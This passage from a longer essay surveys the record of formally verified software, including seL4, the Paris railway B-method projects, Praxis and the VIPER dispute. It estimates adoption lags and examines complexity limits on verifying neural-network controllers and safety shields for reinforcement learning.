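The researchers began using the seL4 kernel in the second phase, when they added ordinary, unverified software to make the vehicles more realistic. The mission computer, which handles communications and plans the route, ran seL4 with two separate compartments, one for the critical software and one for Linux with a camera application. The Red Team received full administrator access to the Linux compartment, as if they had already hacked it. They could wreck the camera application but could not get out of the compartment or disturb the flight, even when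 they attacked the quadcopter in the air. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled.

Boeing's own engineers did most of the work on the helicopter, and *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes the steps in such a conversion. The mission computer had run one large application on Linux. The engineers first moved all of it into a virtual machine on seL4, which made it no safer. They then divided it into several compartments with narrow channels between them, and rewrote the most critical parts as small programs that run directly on seL4. They left the camera software in Linux and expected it to have security holes. An attacker who took over the camera software could still send false data to the mission software, so the mission software checks what it receives.

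In February 2017 the team tested this arrangement with a person on board. Rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer while the helicopter flew itself around hills in Arizona. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not make the flight unsafe, and the safety pilot never touched the controls.

These tests are persuasive because the same kind of attack had succeeded against the original vehicles and the attackers had the source code. But they do not prove that the aircraft was secure. Most of its software had not been proved functionally correct, and the argument connecting seL4's theorems to the security of the whole system remained informal. The tests also excluded hardware tampering and radio jamming.

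Meanwhile the kernel became easier to obtain. In early 2014 the team was offering outsiders documentation and a compiled copy, and by 2017 Fisher and colleagues described seL4 as open source. Andronick (2019), in *Successes in Deployed Verified Software (and Insights on Key Social Factors)*, lists uses in cars, aviation, space, defence and industrial equipment. Her examples include Boeing, a small satellite from the University of New South Wales and a soldier's helmet from Rockwell. She adds that DARPA paid for some of these projects through grants meant to build a community around seL4. Her list does not separate products on sale from trials, and some of the projects may have ended since 2019. It is good evidence that organisations outside the research team wanted the kernel, but weaker evidence that a commercial market would have supported it without public money.

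### What its developers credit

Andronick, a member of the seL4 team, puts performance first in explaining how seL4 came into use. The team treated speed as equal in importance to correctness, because every program on a microkernel depends on how fast it passes messages. The verified kernel needs 227 processor cycles to send a message, compared with 206 for a leading unverified competitor. That difference is about 10%, so an engineer who switches to seL4 loses little speed. The verified kernel is further behind the team's best unverified version, which needs 188 cycles.

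She also credits the work with companies to convert existing systems, and open-sourcing, since engineers want to try a kernel before redesigning a product around it. Her main explanation is social. Kernel programmers and proof specialists worked as one team, in the same building if possible, so that a proof engineer could walk over and ask whether simpler code would slow the kernel down.

The team designed seL4 so that they could verify it. They first built a prototype in Haskell, a programming language that Isabelle/HOL can import automatically, and then rewrote it by hand in C, without several features of C that complicate proofs. They kept interrupts off for most of the time the kernel is running, because code that can be interrupted at any point is much harder to reason about. They also moved decisions about memory out of the kernel, which left less to prove.

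Unlike Astrée's developers, the seL4 team could change both the code and the proof, which makes their project a much better example of Omohundro's advice to build systems that are easy to verify. A German project called Verisoft XT tried to verify an existing product, Microsoft's Hyper-V, which runs several operating systems on one computer. According to Klein and colleagues, the project abandoned the full proof and demonstrated its techniques on a small, idealised program instead. Hyper-V was a harder target in other ways too, but Fisher and colleagues also advise against verifying existing code, based on a range of projects.

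Developers of learned controllers can follow this advice for the filter, the fallback and sometimes the machine, but not for the neural network.

### What a sceptic could have known before 2009

In 2009 seL4 became the first general-purpose kernel to be formally verified. Klein notes in *Correct OS kernel?* that people had been trying to verify operating systems since the 1970s. In 2008 a sceptic could have reasoned much as Dickson later did, and wrongly concluded that it could not be done, because a verified kernel would obviously have been valuable and thirty years of attempts had not produced a general-purpose one.

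A sceptic who said the same in 1980 would have had a much better case. Proof tools could then barely handle pointers, which C programs use everywhere. A team at the University of California, Los Angeles, had spent five person-years on a secure version of Unix and finished 90% of the specification but only 20% of the proofs. The simplifications they made to ease the proof also made the kernel ten times slower. No verified kernel existed in either year, so deciding which sceptic to believe would have required other evidence.

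The UCLA team's earlier attempt seems to have stopped because it needed more labour and better tools, not because the proofs were impossible. If all five of the team's person-years had gone into the proofs, finishing them at the same pace would have taken 25 person-years in total, close to the 20.5 that seL4's specifications, tools and proofs took, though the remaining proofs might have been harder. The reasons are more mixed for learned controllers. Cost was part of the obstacle for the Trane cooling system, but more labour might not help with a robot on an unknown greasy floor.

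A sceptic in 2008 could also have seen that some of the missing parts already existed. Researchers had verified a 320-line kernel in 1989 and an optimising C compiler by 2006, and had worked out how to reason precisely about memory in C. The remaining work was mostly to combine such methods at a larger scale. Formal safe reinforcement learning also has small, complete examples, such as the shielded delivery drone, and it can borrow tools for verifying the filter's code. It most often lacks a certified limit on how wrong the environment model can be, as with Ammann's table-tennis robot.

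The performance penalty would have been a less reliable guide. Verisoft, the predecessor of the Hyper-V project, was still accepting a roughly hundredfold slowdown when seL4 cut the penalty to about 10%. A large slowdown in one project therefore didn't show that every project would have one. The penalty also varies among learned controllers. A tolerant shield helped the delivery drone, but always allowing for ice makes a car useless in town.

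The two cases differ most in their environment. The seL4 team didn't have to predict what programs would do, because the hardware enforces the limits that the kernel sets. A proof that a car is safe has to assume limits on how pedestrians move, because no speed above zero is safe if a pedestrian might appear anywhere at any moment. Nothing on the road enforces those limits.

Some tasks avoid most of this difficulty. In the last phase of the DARPA programme, the researchers gave both aircraft a geofence, a monitor that overrides the other software before the aircraft can leave a permitted area. They proved that the helicopter's version was functionally correct and used seL4 to protect it from tampering. The monitor did not guard a learned policy, but it could, because it works the same way whether a dangerous route comes from a hacker, a programming error or a neural network. Proving that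 the aircraft itself stays inside the area would also require limits on the wind, the position error and the turning distance. Engineers can measure these and add a margin.

A sceptic today is in much the same position on a learned controller behind a geofence as the sceptic of 2008 was on seL4, because the parts exist and somebody has to pay to combine them. The position on a learned driver in city traffic is closer to that of 1980. This comparison may be too favourable to formal proof, since seL4 is famous because it succeeded, and the Hyper-V project might have looked just as promising in 2008.

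## The wider record of verified software, and what elapsed time can show

Astrée and seL4 are well known because they worked, so they are poor guides to what usually happens to a formal method. A list of projects drawn up before their outcomes were known would be a fairer guide. Nobody seems to have made one, but researchers have surveyed dozens of projects at a time, and people who sold formal methods for a living have described their disappointments as well as their successes.

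### Thirty-two deployed systems

Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023) surveyed deployed verified software in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*. They included a system if someone had proven that it has properties from its requirements, and if it was either publicly available on the web or, on strong evidence, in production with several users. They searched the literature, circulated a questionnaire from December 2020 and followed up references. They found 65 candidates and describe 32 of them in the January 2026 revision. The 32 systems vary widely in size and effort, as six of them show.

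| System | Purpose | Thousand lines of code | Person-years | Person-years per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | operating-system kernel | over 10 | 31 | about 3 |
| Sizewell B | shutting down a nuclear reactor | 150 | 250 | 1.7 |
| SHOLIS | advising on helicopter landings on ships | 27 | 19 | 0.7 |
| iFACTS | supporting air traffic controllers | 250 | over 50 | over 0.2 |
| Ironclad Apps | secure processing of data on remote servers | 85 | 3 | 0.04 |
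| HACL* | cryptography | 31 | under 1 | under 0.03 |

The values in the last column vary roughly a hundredfold, partly because the teams proved different things and partly because they worked differently. The HACL* team wrote its library in a language designed for proof and generated the C code from it, while the Sizewell B team had to analyse a program that another company had already written. The figures are also rough. For the control system of a Dutch road tunnel, the survey's overview gives 37,000 lines and 8 person-years, but its description of the project gives about 4,700 lines of Java and two weeks of a doctoral student's time.

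Some of the systems listed as deployed fit that description only loosely. CoSMed, a social media platform with a confidentiality proof, has no users. Microsoft's Hyper-V is in use, but Klein and colleagues report that its verifiers abandoned the proof of the whole program.

Huang and colleagues found that many of the projects they first selected had stopped immediately or shortly after completion, because their teams had built them purely for research. They name the driverless shuttle at Roissy airport in Paris and an operating system called PikeOS as two of the few in constant public use. New projects have started at a nearly constant rate since 2005, whereas we would expect the rate to rise if formal methods were spreading through industry after a long delay. The survey therefore offers no sign that adoption is accelerating, but it cannot settle the question, because the search for candidates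 ended in October 2021 and the survey depends on what people publish.

Huang and colleagues consider it settled that industry can apply formal verification, and blame its limited use mainly on cost and the need for experts. That conclusion does not automatically extend to learned controllers, because the survey contains no machine-learning software. Its easiest cases were programs with simple inputs and outputs that do not interact with an unverified outside world, whereas such interaction is most of what a robot's controller does.

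One of the research systems, the web browser Quark, does have the structure of a shielded controller. Its nearly one million lines of ordinary, unverified code for displaying pages can access the network, the screen or stored cookies only through a kernel of under a thousand lines. The team proved that the kernel enforces certain rules, such as preventing one tab from interfering with another. This gave them a guarantee for the whole browser in less than one person-year. The browser loaded popular websites with 24% overhead. The proof works because the operating system confines the unverified code and the kernel can refuse its requests. A filter on a drone can also refuse a command, but this may not keep the drone safe because it is still moving.

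### What the teams reported

In an earlier survey, Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues (2009, *Verification and Formal Methods*) used questionnaires to ask people involved in 54 industrial projects whether formal methods had helped. They called the sample "highly biased" because they had picked projects they knew about and satisfied users were more likely to reply.

Respondents said that quality had improved in 92% of the projects and worsened in none. Only 10% gave a view on cost, and slightly more of them reported an increase than a saving. Thirty percent reported saving time, 10% reported losing it, and the rest could not tell. The responses therefore gave managers almost no figures for judging whether a proof would pay for itself.

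The survey also shows that one technique can spread while others do not. Three of the 21 projects from the 1990s used model checking, an automatic method that explores every state a design can reach, compared with 16 of the 27 from the following decade. Over the same period, the share that used proof fell from 33% to 22%, though a change that small could be due to chance. Woodcock and colleagues credit faster computers and better theory for the growth of automatic techniques. The growth of model checking is mildly encouraging for shields, because software computes them with a closely related method.

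The effort that verification takes can also fall quickly with practice. *Lessons from Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods* (Miller, 2012) describes two projects that verified processor instructions at Rockwell Collins, an avionics company. The first project took 308 hours per instruction and the second took 38. The second processor was simpler, with about a fifth as many transistors, and Woodcock and colleagues add that the team's techniques failed on its more complex instructions. Still, a company that judged the method by its first attempt would have overestimated the later effort several times over.

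Miller's most relevant example for learned controllers is an adaptive flight-control system, one that adjusts its own settings in flight, which Lockheed Martin designed for an unmanned aircraft. One team tested the logic that handles redundant sensors and faults, and another applied model checking to it. The model-checking team found 12 errors with 40% of the total effort, while the testing team used the other 60% and found none. In a second phase, the model-checking team found five more errors in a part of the system that makes heavy use of matrix arithmetic, but Miller concluded that numerically intensive systems were still a challenge. A neural network consists largely of matrix arithmetic, so the results suggest that by about 2008 model checking could handle the logic around a learned controller but not the controller itself, since specialised tools for neural networks came later.

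### Trains and the B method

Railways are the best example of formal methods becoming routine in software that controls heavy machines. Jean-Raymond Abrial developed the B method after working on the specification language Z. Woodcock and colleagues describe three uses of B in Paris: a speed-control system for the suburban trains on RER Line A, in service since 1989; the driverless Métro Line 14, which opened in October 1998; and the Roissy shuttle, which opened in 2007.

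Engineers who use B start with an abstract model of what the software should do and refine it in steps into a concrete model that a tool translates into code. Each step requires proofs. Suppose the track consists of blocks, and the safety rule is that no block holds two trains. The abstract model records which block each train is in. It has one operation, which moves a train into the next block if that block is empty. The engineers must prove that if no block holds two trains before the move, none does afterwards. The proof is easy because only one train has moved and its new block was empty.

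The concrete model replaces the record with something a computer can store, such as a row of bits where 1 means a block is occupied. The engineers then prove that every operation on the bits matches one on the abstract model, much as the seL4 team did for its scheduler.

The real models are far larger. Line 14 required 27,800 proofs. A tool completed nearly 92% of them automatically, and people finished the other 2,250 or so in about seven person-months. Nine years later, the shuttle required 43,610 proofs, and people had to help with only 3.3% of them. Neither project performed unit tests. The engineers relied on the proofs and on tests of the whole system, which all succeeded. Woodcock and colleagues report that this cut costs significantly.

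These proofs come closer to physical behaviour than those for seL4, since the safety-critical software on Line 14 starts and stops trains and opens doors. But the B models contain little physics. One property in the shuttle's model, quoted by Huang and colleagues, requires the software to treat a block as occupied whenever a train has cut a light beam at its edge or a detector in the block has been triggered. This rule is cautious, because a false detection only stops the shuttle. The proof assumes that a sensor will detect a real train and that the brakes will stop the shuttle within the distance allowed.

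Railway engineers can establish those facts separately because they control the surroundings. The trains are all alike, the rails fix their path, and platform doors keep passengers off the track on Line 14. A stationary train is normally safe, so the software can simply stop the train if something goes wrong. Huang and colleagues report that B suits software based on discrete logic but not continuous calculation. A B-verified monitor of this kind could check a learned controller for a train, but B would not help much with a drone in gusty wind.

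Another reason the Paris transport operator paid for its first system was to run 25% more traffic on Line A without reducing safety. A proof that lets a customer do more with existing equipment is easier to sell than one that only lowers an already low accident rate. The equivalent for a warehouse would be a shield that let robots drive faster near people.

### Methods that worked and did not spread

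The British company Praxis, later Altran UK, built its business on formal methods. *Formal verification* (White, Matthews and Chapman, 2017) describes techniques that moved from universities into companies through training and partnerships and are now used in systems of national importance. But the paper also places their impact within an "industrial niche" and calls the wider software industry resistant to them.

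Other people from the company report similar results in more detail. Amey (2004) reports in *Dear Sir, Yours faithfully* that the code for Lockheed's C130J transport aircraft had ten to a hundred times fewer faults than comparable software and was produced for a quarter of the expected cost. In 1992 Praxis delivered CDIS, an information system for air traffic controllers in London. Jones and Thomas (2022) write in *The Development and Deployment of Formal Methods in the UK* that it failed so rarely that staff had to be taught again how to restart it. Martyn Thomas co-founded Praxis and Amey worked there, so both had reasons to choose flattering examples.

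If the examples were typical, slow adoption would be the natural explanation for why the methods are not used more widely, since methods that deliver better software for less money are both feasible and worth paying for. Amey takes roughly this view and says that industry rejected the methods without careful analysis. But the projects may have gone well because unusually good engineers worked on them, in which case other companies would have gained less.

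Success on one project also did not reliably lead to another. The US National Security Agency asked Praxis to build Tokeneer, a system that controls entry to a secure room, to find out whether formal methods were practical. The work took 260 person-days, and the agency could find no faults and praised the team's productivity. Jones and Thomas report that the project led to no further purchases by the agency. When Britain's air traffic service was considering iFACTS, somebody at a meeting objected that once the regulator had seen a formal proof, it might demand such strong evidence every time. The service went ahead, but the objection shows that a customer can have a reason to avoid a proof because its success could raise the regulator's expectations.

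From the early 1980s until 1993, IBM's laboratory at Hursley in England worked with Oxford University to specify parts of CICS, a large program that banks and shops use to process transactions, in the Z notation. The engineers found more of their mistakes early, and the two organisations won a national award for the work in 1992. When several of the participants met again in 2011, they found little trace of Z at Hursley. Jones and Thomas think this was because too many of Z's supporters had changed jobs and less sympathetic managers had replaced others. This case does not fit the adoption-lag reading, in which organisations adopt a method late and then keep using it.

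Sizewell B shows that a regulator can get software formally verified by requiring it. Westinghouse had written the reactor's protection software without a formal specification, and the British nuclear inspectorate required formal verification afterwards. The project eventually involved more than 80 people and cost £7 million, largely because they had to translate the specification by hand. They found no major faults. Jones and Thomas conclude that developers and verifiers should work together from the start, as the seL4 team did.

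Some advocates report wider use. In *Formal Methods in Industry*, ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues (2024) state that industry applies formal methods widely, with examples from Amazon's cloud services and from ASML, which makes chipmaking machines. Rod Chapman, who had co-written the Altran account seven years earlier, worked at Amazon by then. The two descriptions are compatible, because a method can have users in many industries and still be rare in each. Woodcock and colleagues had already found some activity in every industry they asked about.

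### The VIPER dispute

In the 1980s, the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a British defence laboratory, designed the VIPER microprocessor for safety-critical equipment. VIPER's promoters advertised its design as mathematically proven. Avra Cohn at Cambridge had proved by machine that a model of the chip's main steps matched the specification. But she had only partly connected that model to a more detailed description of the circuits, and the designers covered the remaining steps with less rigorous checks.

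Cohn herself warned in 1989 that a proof relates one description of a chip to another and can't establish that the silicon works. Charter Technologies, which was licensed to sell VIPER, sold far fewer chips than it had hoped. In 1991 it sued the Ministry of Defence for misrepresenting how much had been proved, but went into liquidation before a court heard the case. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie tells the story in *Mechanizing Proof* (2001).

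Several explanations fit this failure. The team did not complete the proof with the tools of the time, which supports the view that it was infeasible in the 1980s. Few customers wanted the chip even when they believed the proof, which suggests low demand. The dispute may also have made later buyers more cautious, which would lengthen any delay in adoption. A robot maker that called its product "provably safe" would risk a similar dispute if its proof covered the filter but nobody had checked the model of the robot.

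### Two predictions

In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that proof would never play the role in software that it plays in mathematics. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, discuss it, simplify it and use the result elsewhere. The three argued that proofs about programs are too long and dull for anyone to read. They also argued that specifications of real programs are about as complicated as the programs, and that programs change constantly. Because a small change can have large effects, an earlier proof may be useless for the new version. They saw no reason to believe that success with small programs would scale to large ones.

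They were right that few people would read such proofs, but this mattered less than they expected. Hardly anyone has read all 200,000 lines of the original seL4 proof, but a small, trusted part of Isabelle/HOL checks every step. Astrée's analysis of million-line programs also counts against their scepticism about scale. Their point about specifications has held up better, since seL4's abstract specification is more than half as long as its C code. The evidence on how much work it takes to verify changes is mixed. Huang and colleagues report that developers of iFACTS can check a small change in seconds, whereas one change to seL4 took a person-year.

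Edsger Dijkstra, a pioneer of programming theory, was too optimistic. Amey recalls that in 1972 he hoped programmers would be producing systems virtually free of bugs before the decade was over, at a small fraction of the cost. Anyone who relied on the forecast from De Millo's group would have wrongly concluded that program proof couldn't be done, while anyone who relied on Dijkstra's would have wrongly expected people to be doing it everywhere soon.

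Tony Hoare's 1996 paper, *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, explains much of why people did less formal verification than was possible. He attributed software's reliability to careful design reviews, well-chosen tests, years of removing errors from products already in use, and deliberate over-engineering, such as extra checks that catch a fault before it does damage. He thought formal methods had mostly helped indirectly, by teaching programmers to think clearly.

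Deployed learning controllers fit this description well. Google's two checks and fallback for its cooling system are over-engineering, and Boston Dynamics records its robots' falls and uses them to remove errors. Hoare's answer is the low-demand reading, even though he had spent much of his career on formal proof.

### What the successes leave out

Astrée and seL4 reached products, but that does not show that formal safe reinforcement learning eventually will. Reasoning from these famous successes ignores methods such as Z at Hursley, and presumably many others that left no published history. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that papers usually report successful verification, so their survey has the same gap.

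The other mistake is to estimate how long adoption takes only from methods that were adopted. Suppose five methods appeared 30 years ago. One reached products after 10 years and another after 20, while the other three are still unused. The average for the two successes is 15 years, but the median for all five is more than 30, and is infinite if none of the three is ever adopted. Judged against the 15-year average, a method unused after 20 years would seem badly overdue, even though most of the five were also unused at that point.

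Leaving out failures makes eventual adoption look more likely than it is, but it also makes a few years without adoption look like a worse sign than they are.

### How long adoption took

The usual benchmark for software comes from Samuel Redwine and William Riddle, who reviewed the histories of a range of technologies in *Software Technology Maturation* (1985) and concluded that a technology generally takes 15 to 20 years to get from first idea to being usable by most professionals. Formal methods have not reached that point in 50 years, so the table uses a much easier test, first use in one important product or vehicle.

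| Case | First use | Years since the general theory | Years since a later milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caveat at Airbus | 2002 | 33 (Hoare's logic, 1969) | 3 (first Airbus results, 1999) |
| Astrée on A380 code | 2004 | 27 (Cousots' paper, 1977) | 3 (work on the tool begins, 2001) |
| B method on Métro Line 14 | 1998 | 29 (Hoare's logic, 1969) | 19 (Abrial begins work on Z, 1979) |
| seL4 in a piloted helicopter | 2017 | 48 (Hoare's logic, 1969) | 8 (proof finished, 2009) |
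| Transputer arithmetic unit | by 1990 | 21 (Hoare's logic, 1969) | at most 4 (chip project begins, 1986) |
| HACL* in the Firefox browser | 2017 | 48 (Hoare's logic, 1969) | 1 (first published results, 2016) |

The length of the wait depends more on the starting point than on the case. The median wait is about 31 years counted from the theory and less than four counted from the later milestone. Slides from BCS, the British professional body for computing, suggest that the first paper on formal methods was a proof Alan Turing presented in 1949. Counted from that proof, Line 14 would be a 49-year wait.

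The two fastest cases, the transputer and HACL*, both implemented published standards. Inmos, the British maker of the transputer microprocessor, faced months of testing for the unit that does arithmetic with fractions. Woodcock and colleagues report that each month of delay would have cost about $1 million. The engineers wrote the international standard for such arithmetic as a formal specification and derived the chip's internal program from it. They finished at least three months ahead of a conventional team working in parallel. With HACL*, Firefox could replace one routine with a verified version that does the same job.

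In both cases the specification already existed, the environment hardly mattered, and the new part could directly replace the old one. A shield can also be added to an existing controller without changing the learned policy. But no published standard defines safe movement for a particular robot in a particular building, so the robot's maker can't expect to adopt formal methods as quickly as Inmos did.

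### What nine years of non-use is worth

Dickson's argument treats non-use as evidence that a method is infeasible. How strong that evidence is depends on how surprising the non-use would be if the method were feasible. Suppose first that only two readings are possible. On the infeasibility reading, nobody can use the method, so non-use is certain. On the adoption-lag reading, the method will reach products eventually, and S(t) is the probability that it has not done so after t years. The likelihood ratio, which is the factor by which non-use should multiply the odds in favour of infeasibility, is then

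1 / S(t)

A simple choice for S(t) is a curve that halves every m years, where m is the median lag:

S(t) = 2^(−t/m)

Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues released the first paper on shielding for learning agents in 2017, nine years ago. (It appeared at a conference in 2018, so eight years is also a fair count.) If the median lag is 20 years, S(9) is 2^(−0.45), or 0.73, so a feasible method would have a 73% chance of still being unused. The likelihood ratio in favor of infeasibility is 1/0.73, or about 1.37. Someone who began with even odds would now put the probability of infeasibility at 1.37/2.37, or 58%.

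The table repeats the calculation with other inputs. All of them are illustrative, since no one has measured S(t) for formal methods.

| Years of non-use | Median lag | Chance that a feasible method is still unused | Infeasibility, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20 years | 73% | 58% |
| 9 | 7 years | 41% | 71% |
| 30 | 20 years | 35% | 74% |
| 9 | 20 years, but half are never adopted | 87% | 54% |

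A median of seven years is close to the time between seL4's proof and the helicopter flight. Shields were less finished in 2017 than seL4 was in 2009, so that median doesn't suit them. The figure of 30 years applies if the count starts with Simplex in the 1990s, because Simplex already guarded an untrusted controller with a proof about a model. But the median lag must be measured from the same kind of event. If the count starts with an early theory, the matching median is the 31 years from the adoption table, and the result falls from 74% to 66%.

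The surveys suggest allowing for feasible methods that nobody ever adopts, and the last row does so. If half of all feasible methods stay unused forever, S(t) can never fall below one half. The likelihood ratio can then never exceed 2, and even a century of non-use would raise the probability of infeasibility only from 50% to 67%. Secret use has a similar effect. If companies hid half of all adoptions, outsiders would see the same pattern as if those adoptions had never happened.

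The curve also overstates early adoption. With a median of 20 years, it gives a method the same 3.4% chance of reaching a product in its first year as in any later year, although a new method usually has no tools and few people who understand it. If no method reaches a product in its first five years and the median stays at 20, S(9) rises to 0.83 and the probability of infeasibility, the first result in the table, drops from 58% to 55%. With a median of seven years, the same five-year delay has the opposite effect, because half of all adoptions must then happen in the sixth and seventh years. S(9) falls to 0.25, and the probability of infeasibility rises to 80%.

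With a median of 20 years, the evidence changes a reader's estimate only slightly. A reader who started at 25% for infeasibility would end at 31%, and one who started at 80% would end at 85%. Most of the disagreement comes from their earlier beliefs, for instance about how well anyone can model a busy street.

Elapsed time is even less useful for distinguishing infeasibility from low demand, because a method will remain unused whether nobody can build it or nobody wants it. If all three explanations start out equally likely and the median adoption lag is 20 years, then after nine years of non-use the probabilities are 37% each for infeasibility and low demand and 27% for adoption lag. Further waiting would keep lowering the probability of adoption lag but would not change the ratio between the other two.

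Failed attempts would be much stronger evidence of infeasibility than elapsed time alone. For example, nine years in which several car makers had tried to build a shield for city driving and given up would be stronger evidence than nine years in which none had tried. Suppose a capable, well-funded team has an even chance of success when a proof is feasible and none when it is not. Each failure then doubles the odds in favour of infeasibility, so three independent failures would raise its probability from 50% to 89%.

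## Which obstacles are limits of principle and which are costs

A proof that useful guarantees are impossible would settle the question. No such proof exists, but several narrower theorems seem to support the view that formal safe reinforcement learning cannot scale. How much support each one gives depends on what it rules out, since a theorem about all neural networks may not apply to a safety filter for one robot.

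### Exact verification of a network

Much of the theory of neural network verification concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the sum is positive, the ReLU is active and passes it on; otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. If an engineer fixes which ReLUs are active, the network reduces to linear equations, and a computer can quickly check whether any permitted input leads to a forbidden output. But n ReLUs have 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

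Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that no fast method can verify every neural network, because the problem is NP-complete. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would give fast methods for all of them, including many scheduling and packing problems. Nobody has found one in more than fifty years, and most computer scientists believe none exists, though nobody has proved it.

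Their argument turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. Each clause of the puzzle lists three statements, at least one of which must be true, and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can check a clause:

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c))

y is 0 if a, b and c are all 0, and exactly 1 if at least one of them is 1. The last layer adds up the results, so with 50 clauses the output can reach 50 only if the puzzle has a solution. A tool that could quickly decide whether any such network's output can reach 50 could therefore solve any such puzzle.

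The proof needs inputs that are exactly 0 or 1, or very close, because three inputs of one third would also satisfy the formula. Katz and colleagues added a component to exclude fractions, but Sälzer and Lange (2021) found in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* that it excluded nothing. They repaired the proof by replacing that component with |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. They also showed that the problem is already NP-hard for networks with just one layer, so using shallower networks does not avoid the hardness.

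Keeping the number of inputs small helps more. A layer of ReLUs divides the input space into regions within which the network is linear. With 100 ReLUs and three inputs, there are at most about 167,000 regions, which a computer can check one at a time, but with 20 inputs there can be 7 × 10²⁰. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under a standard assumption, no method can do essentially better than this enumeration in the worst case.

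Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, constructs networks that stay hard to verify exactly after small random changes to every weight. Hard networks therefore do not all depend on an exact alignment of weights that a little noise would break, as had been hoped. Such noise does make the hard cases easy for the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, which is roughly why that method works well despite a terrible worst case.

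None of this shows that the networks engineers train in practice are hard to verify, and Soltanalian explicitly makes no such claim. Katz and colleagues tested their tool on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system's version for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, but the tool often had to try both cases for only about 10% of them, and its bounds settled the rest. Thirty ReLUs have about a billion combinations, which is still a lot to check but far fewer than the roughly 10⁹⁰ for all 300. The tool proved several properties, found counterexamples to others and ran out of time on a few.

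NP-completeness rules out a verification tool that is fast, exact and works for every network, but not proofs about particular controllers. It does mean that nobody can promise in advance how long the next proof will take. This is a practical problem for a manufacturer with a release date, especially if every retrained network needs a new proof. A single proof that covers all the slightly different versions of a network may be even harder. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) places verification with uncertain weights in a complexity class at least as hard as NP, even for the simplest networks and the tightest tolerances.

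### Safe sets and the number of variables

A controller that relies on a barrier function needs a control-invariant set. The most general way to compute one is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which treats control as a game against disturbances such as wind. An engineer chooses a function that measures how far each state is from an accident. For every starting state, a computer then calculates the smallest margin the machine will have under the best possible control and the worst possible disturbance. The states where this margin is at least zero form the largest safe set that any controller could maintain.

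The standard method stores the margin at points on a grid, so each additional state variable multiplies the grid's size. The table uses 100 points per variable and four bytes per point.

| State variables | Example | Grid points | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | car approaching an obstacle (gap and speed) | 10⁴ | 40 kilobytes |
| 6 | drone treated as a point (position and velocity in three directions) | 10¹² | 4 terabytes |
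| 10 | drone that also has to tilt and turn | 10²⁰ | 400 million terabytes |
| 14 | robot arm with seven joints (angle and speed of each) | 10²⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁶ terabytes |

Faster computers barely increase the number of variables that can be handled. If computing power doubles every two years, handling one more variable takes about 13 years, and going from six variables to ten takes 53. The published rules of thumb have barely changed either. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (Chen and Tomlin, 2015) states that problems become intractable at approximately five dimensions, and *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) still puts the practical range at typically fewer than six.

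This growth comes from the grid, however, and some problems don't need the full grid. Chen and Tomlin show that when a system splits into independent parts, an engineer can solve each part separately and combine the answers exactly. Suppose the point-like drone has to stay inside a rectangular room, and separate motors push it along each of the three axes. The problem then splits into three with two variables each, so three grids of 10,000 points replace one of 10¹². Real drones have to tilt to move sideways, which links the axes, so this method does not always work.

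A backup manoeuvre needs no grid, because the controller simulates one path from the current state instead of solving for every state. Researchers have also trained neural networks to approximate the margin. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports accurate results on problems with up to 80 dimensions. But an accurate approximation may still be wrong at the edge of the safe set, where errors matter most, so it needs a separate check before it can support a proof.

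Shields run into the same multiplication. The time to compute one grows only in proportion to the number of states, actions and moves ahead, but the number of states can grow very quickly. A model of a delivery drone with 4,000 positions, eight wind directions and ten battery levels has 320,000 states. Adding a second drone that could be in any of the 4,000 positions raises the total to 1.3 billion, and adding a third raises it to about 5 trillion. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that current methods can handle billions of states, so this model would be feasible with two drones and probably not with three, unless somebody found a simpler way to represent the other drones.

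Some shielding problems are harder in principle. If the agent cannot observe the full state, or if several agents act on separate information, finding the best safe behaviour can be undecidable, meaning that no procedure, however slow, gives the right answer in every case. Researchers still build shields for partly hidden environments by permitting only actions they can show to be safe, so these shields also block some safe actions.

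### Why undecidability did not stop software proof

Software verification started with a worse theoretical obstacle than NP-completeness. An algorithm can solve any NP-complete problem given enough time, but program correctness is undecidable, so no algorithm can settle it for every program.

No tool can always decide whether a program will ever divide by zero. If one could, it could also decide whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. We could take any program that contains no division and add a division by zero as its last step. The new program would divide by zero exactly when the original finishes, so checking the new program for division by zero would settle whether the original finishes.

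Astrée and seL4 are possible despite theorems of this kind because the theorems rule out only a tool that correctly answers yes or no for every program, and engineers never needed one. Astrée may raise false alarms and only has to work well on one family of programs, and the seL4 team designed its kernel so that it could be proved correct. Huang and colleagues describe routine verification work as a loop in which people try a proof, see it fail, change the program, the specification or the proof, and try again.

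Programs also have an advantage that the theorem does not capture. A programmer usually has some reason to think a program will work, and a proof often makes that reason precise. Nobody has such a reason for each weight in a trained network, and the simplest proof that the network has some property may well be a check of millions of cases.

### Whether learned controllers allow the same moves

Verification tools already compute loose, conservative bounds for networks. But Froese and colleagues show that even approximating a ReLU network's largest output within any fixed factor is NP-hard, so any fast method must give very loose bounds for some networks unless P = NP. In practice, as with Astrée, the bounds only need to be good enough for the family being verified. Engineers can help by keeping networks small, since Sälzer and Lange confirm that verification takes polynomial time when the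 number of ReLUs has a fixed limit.

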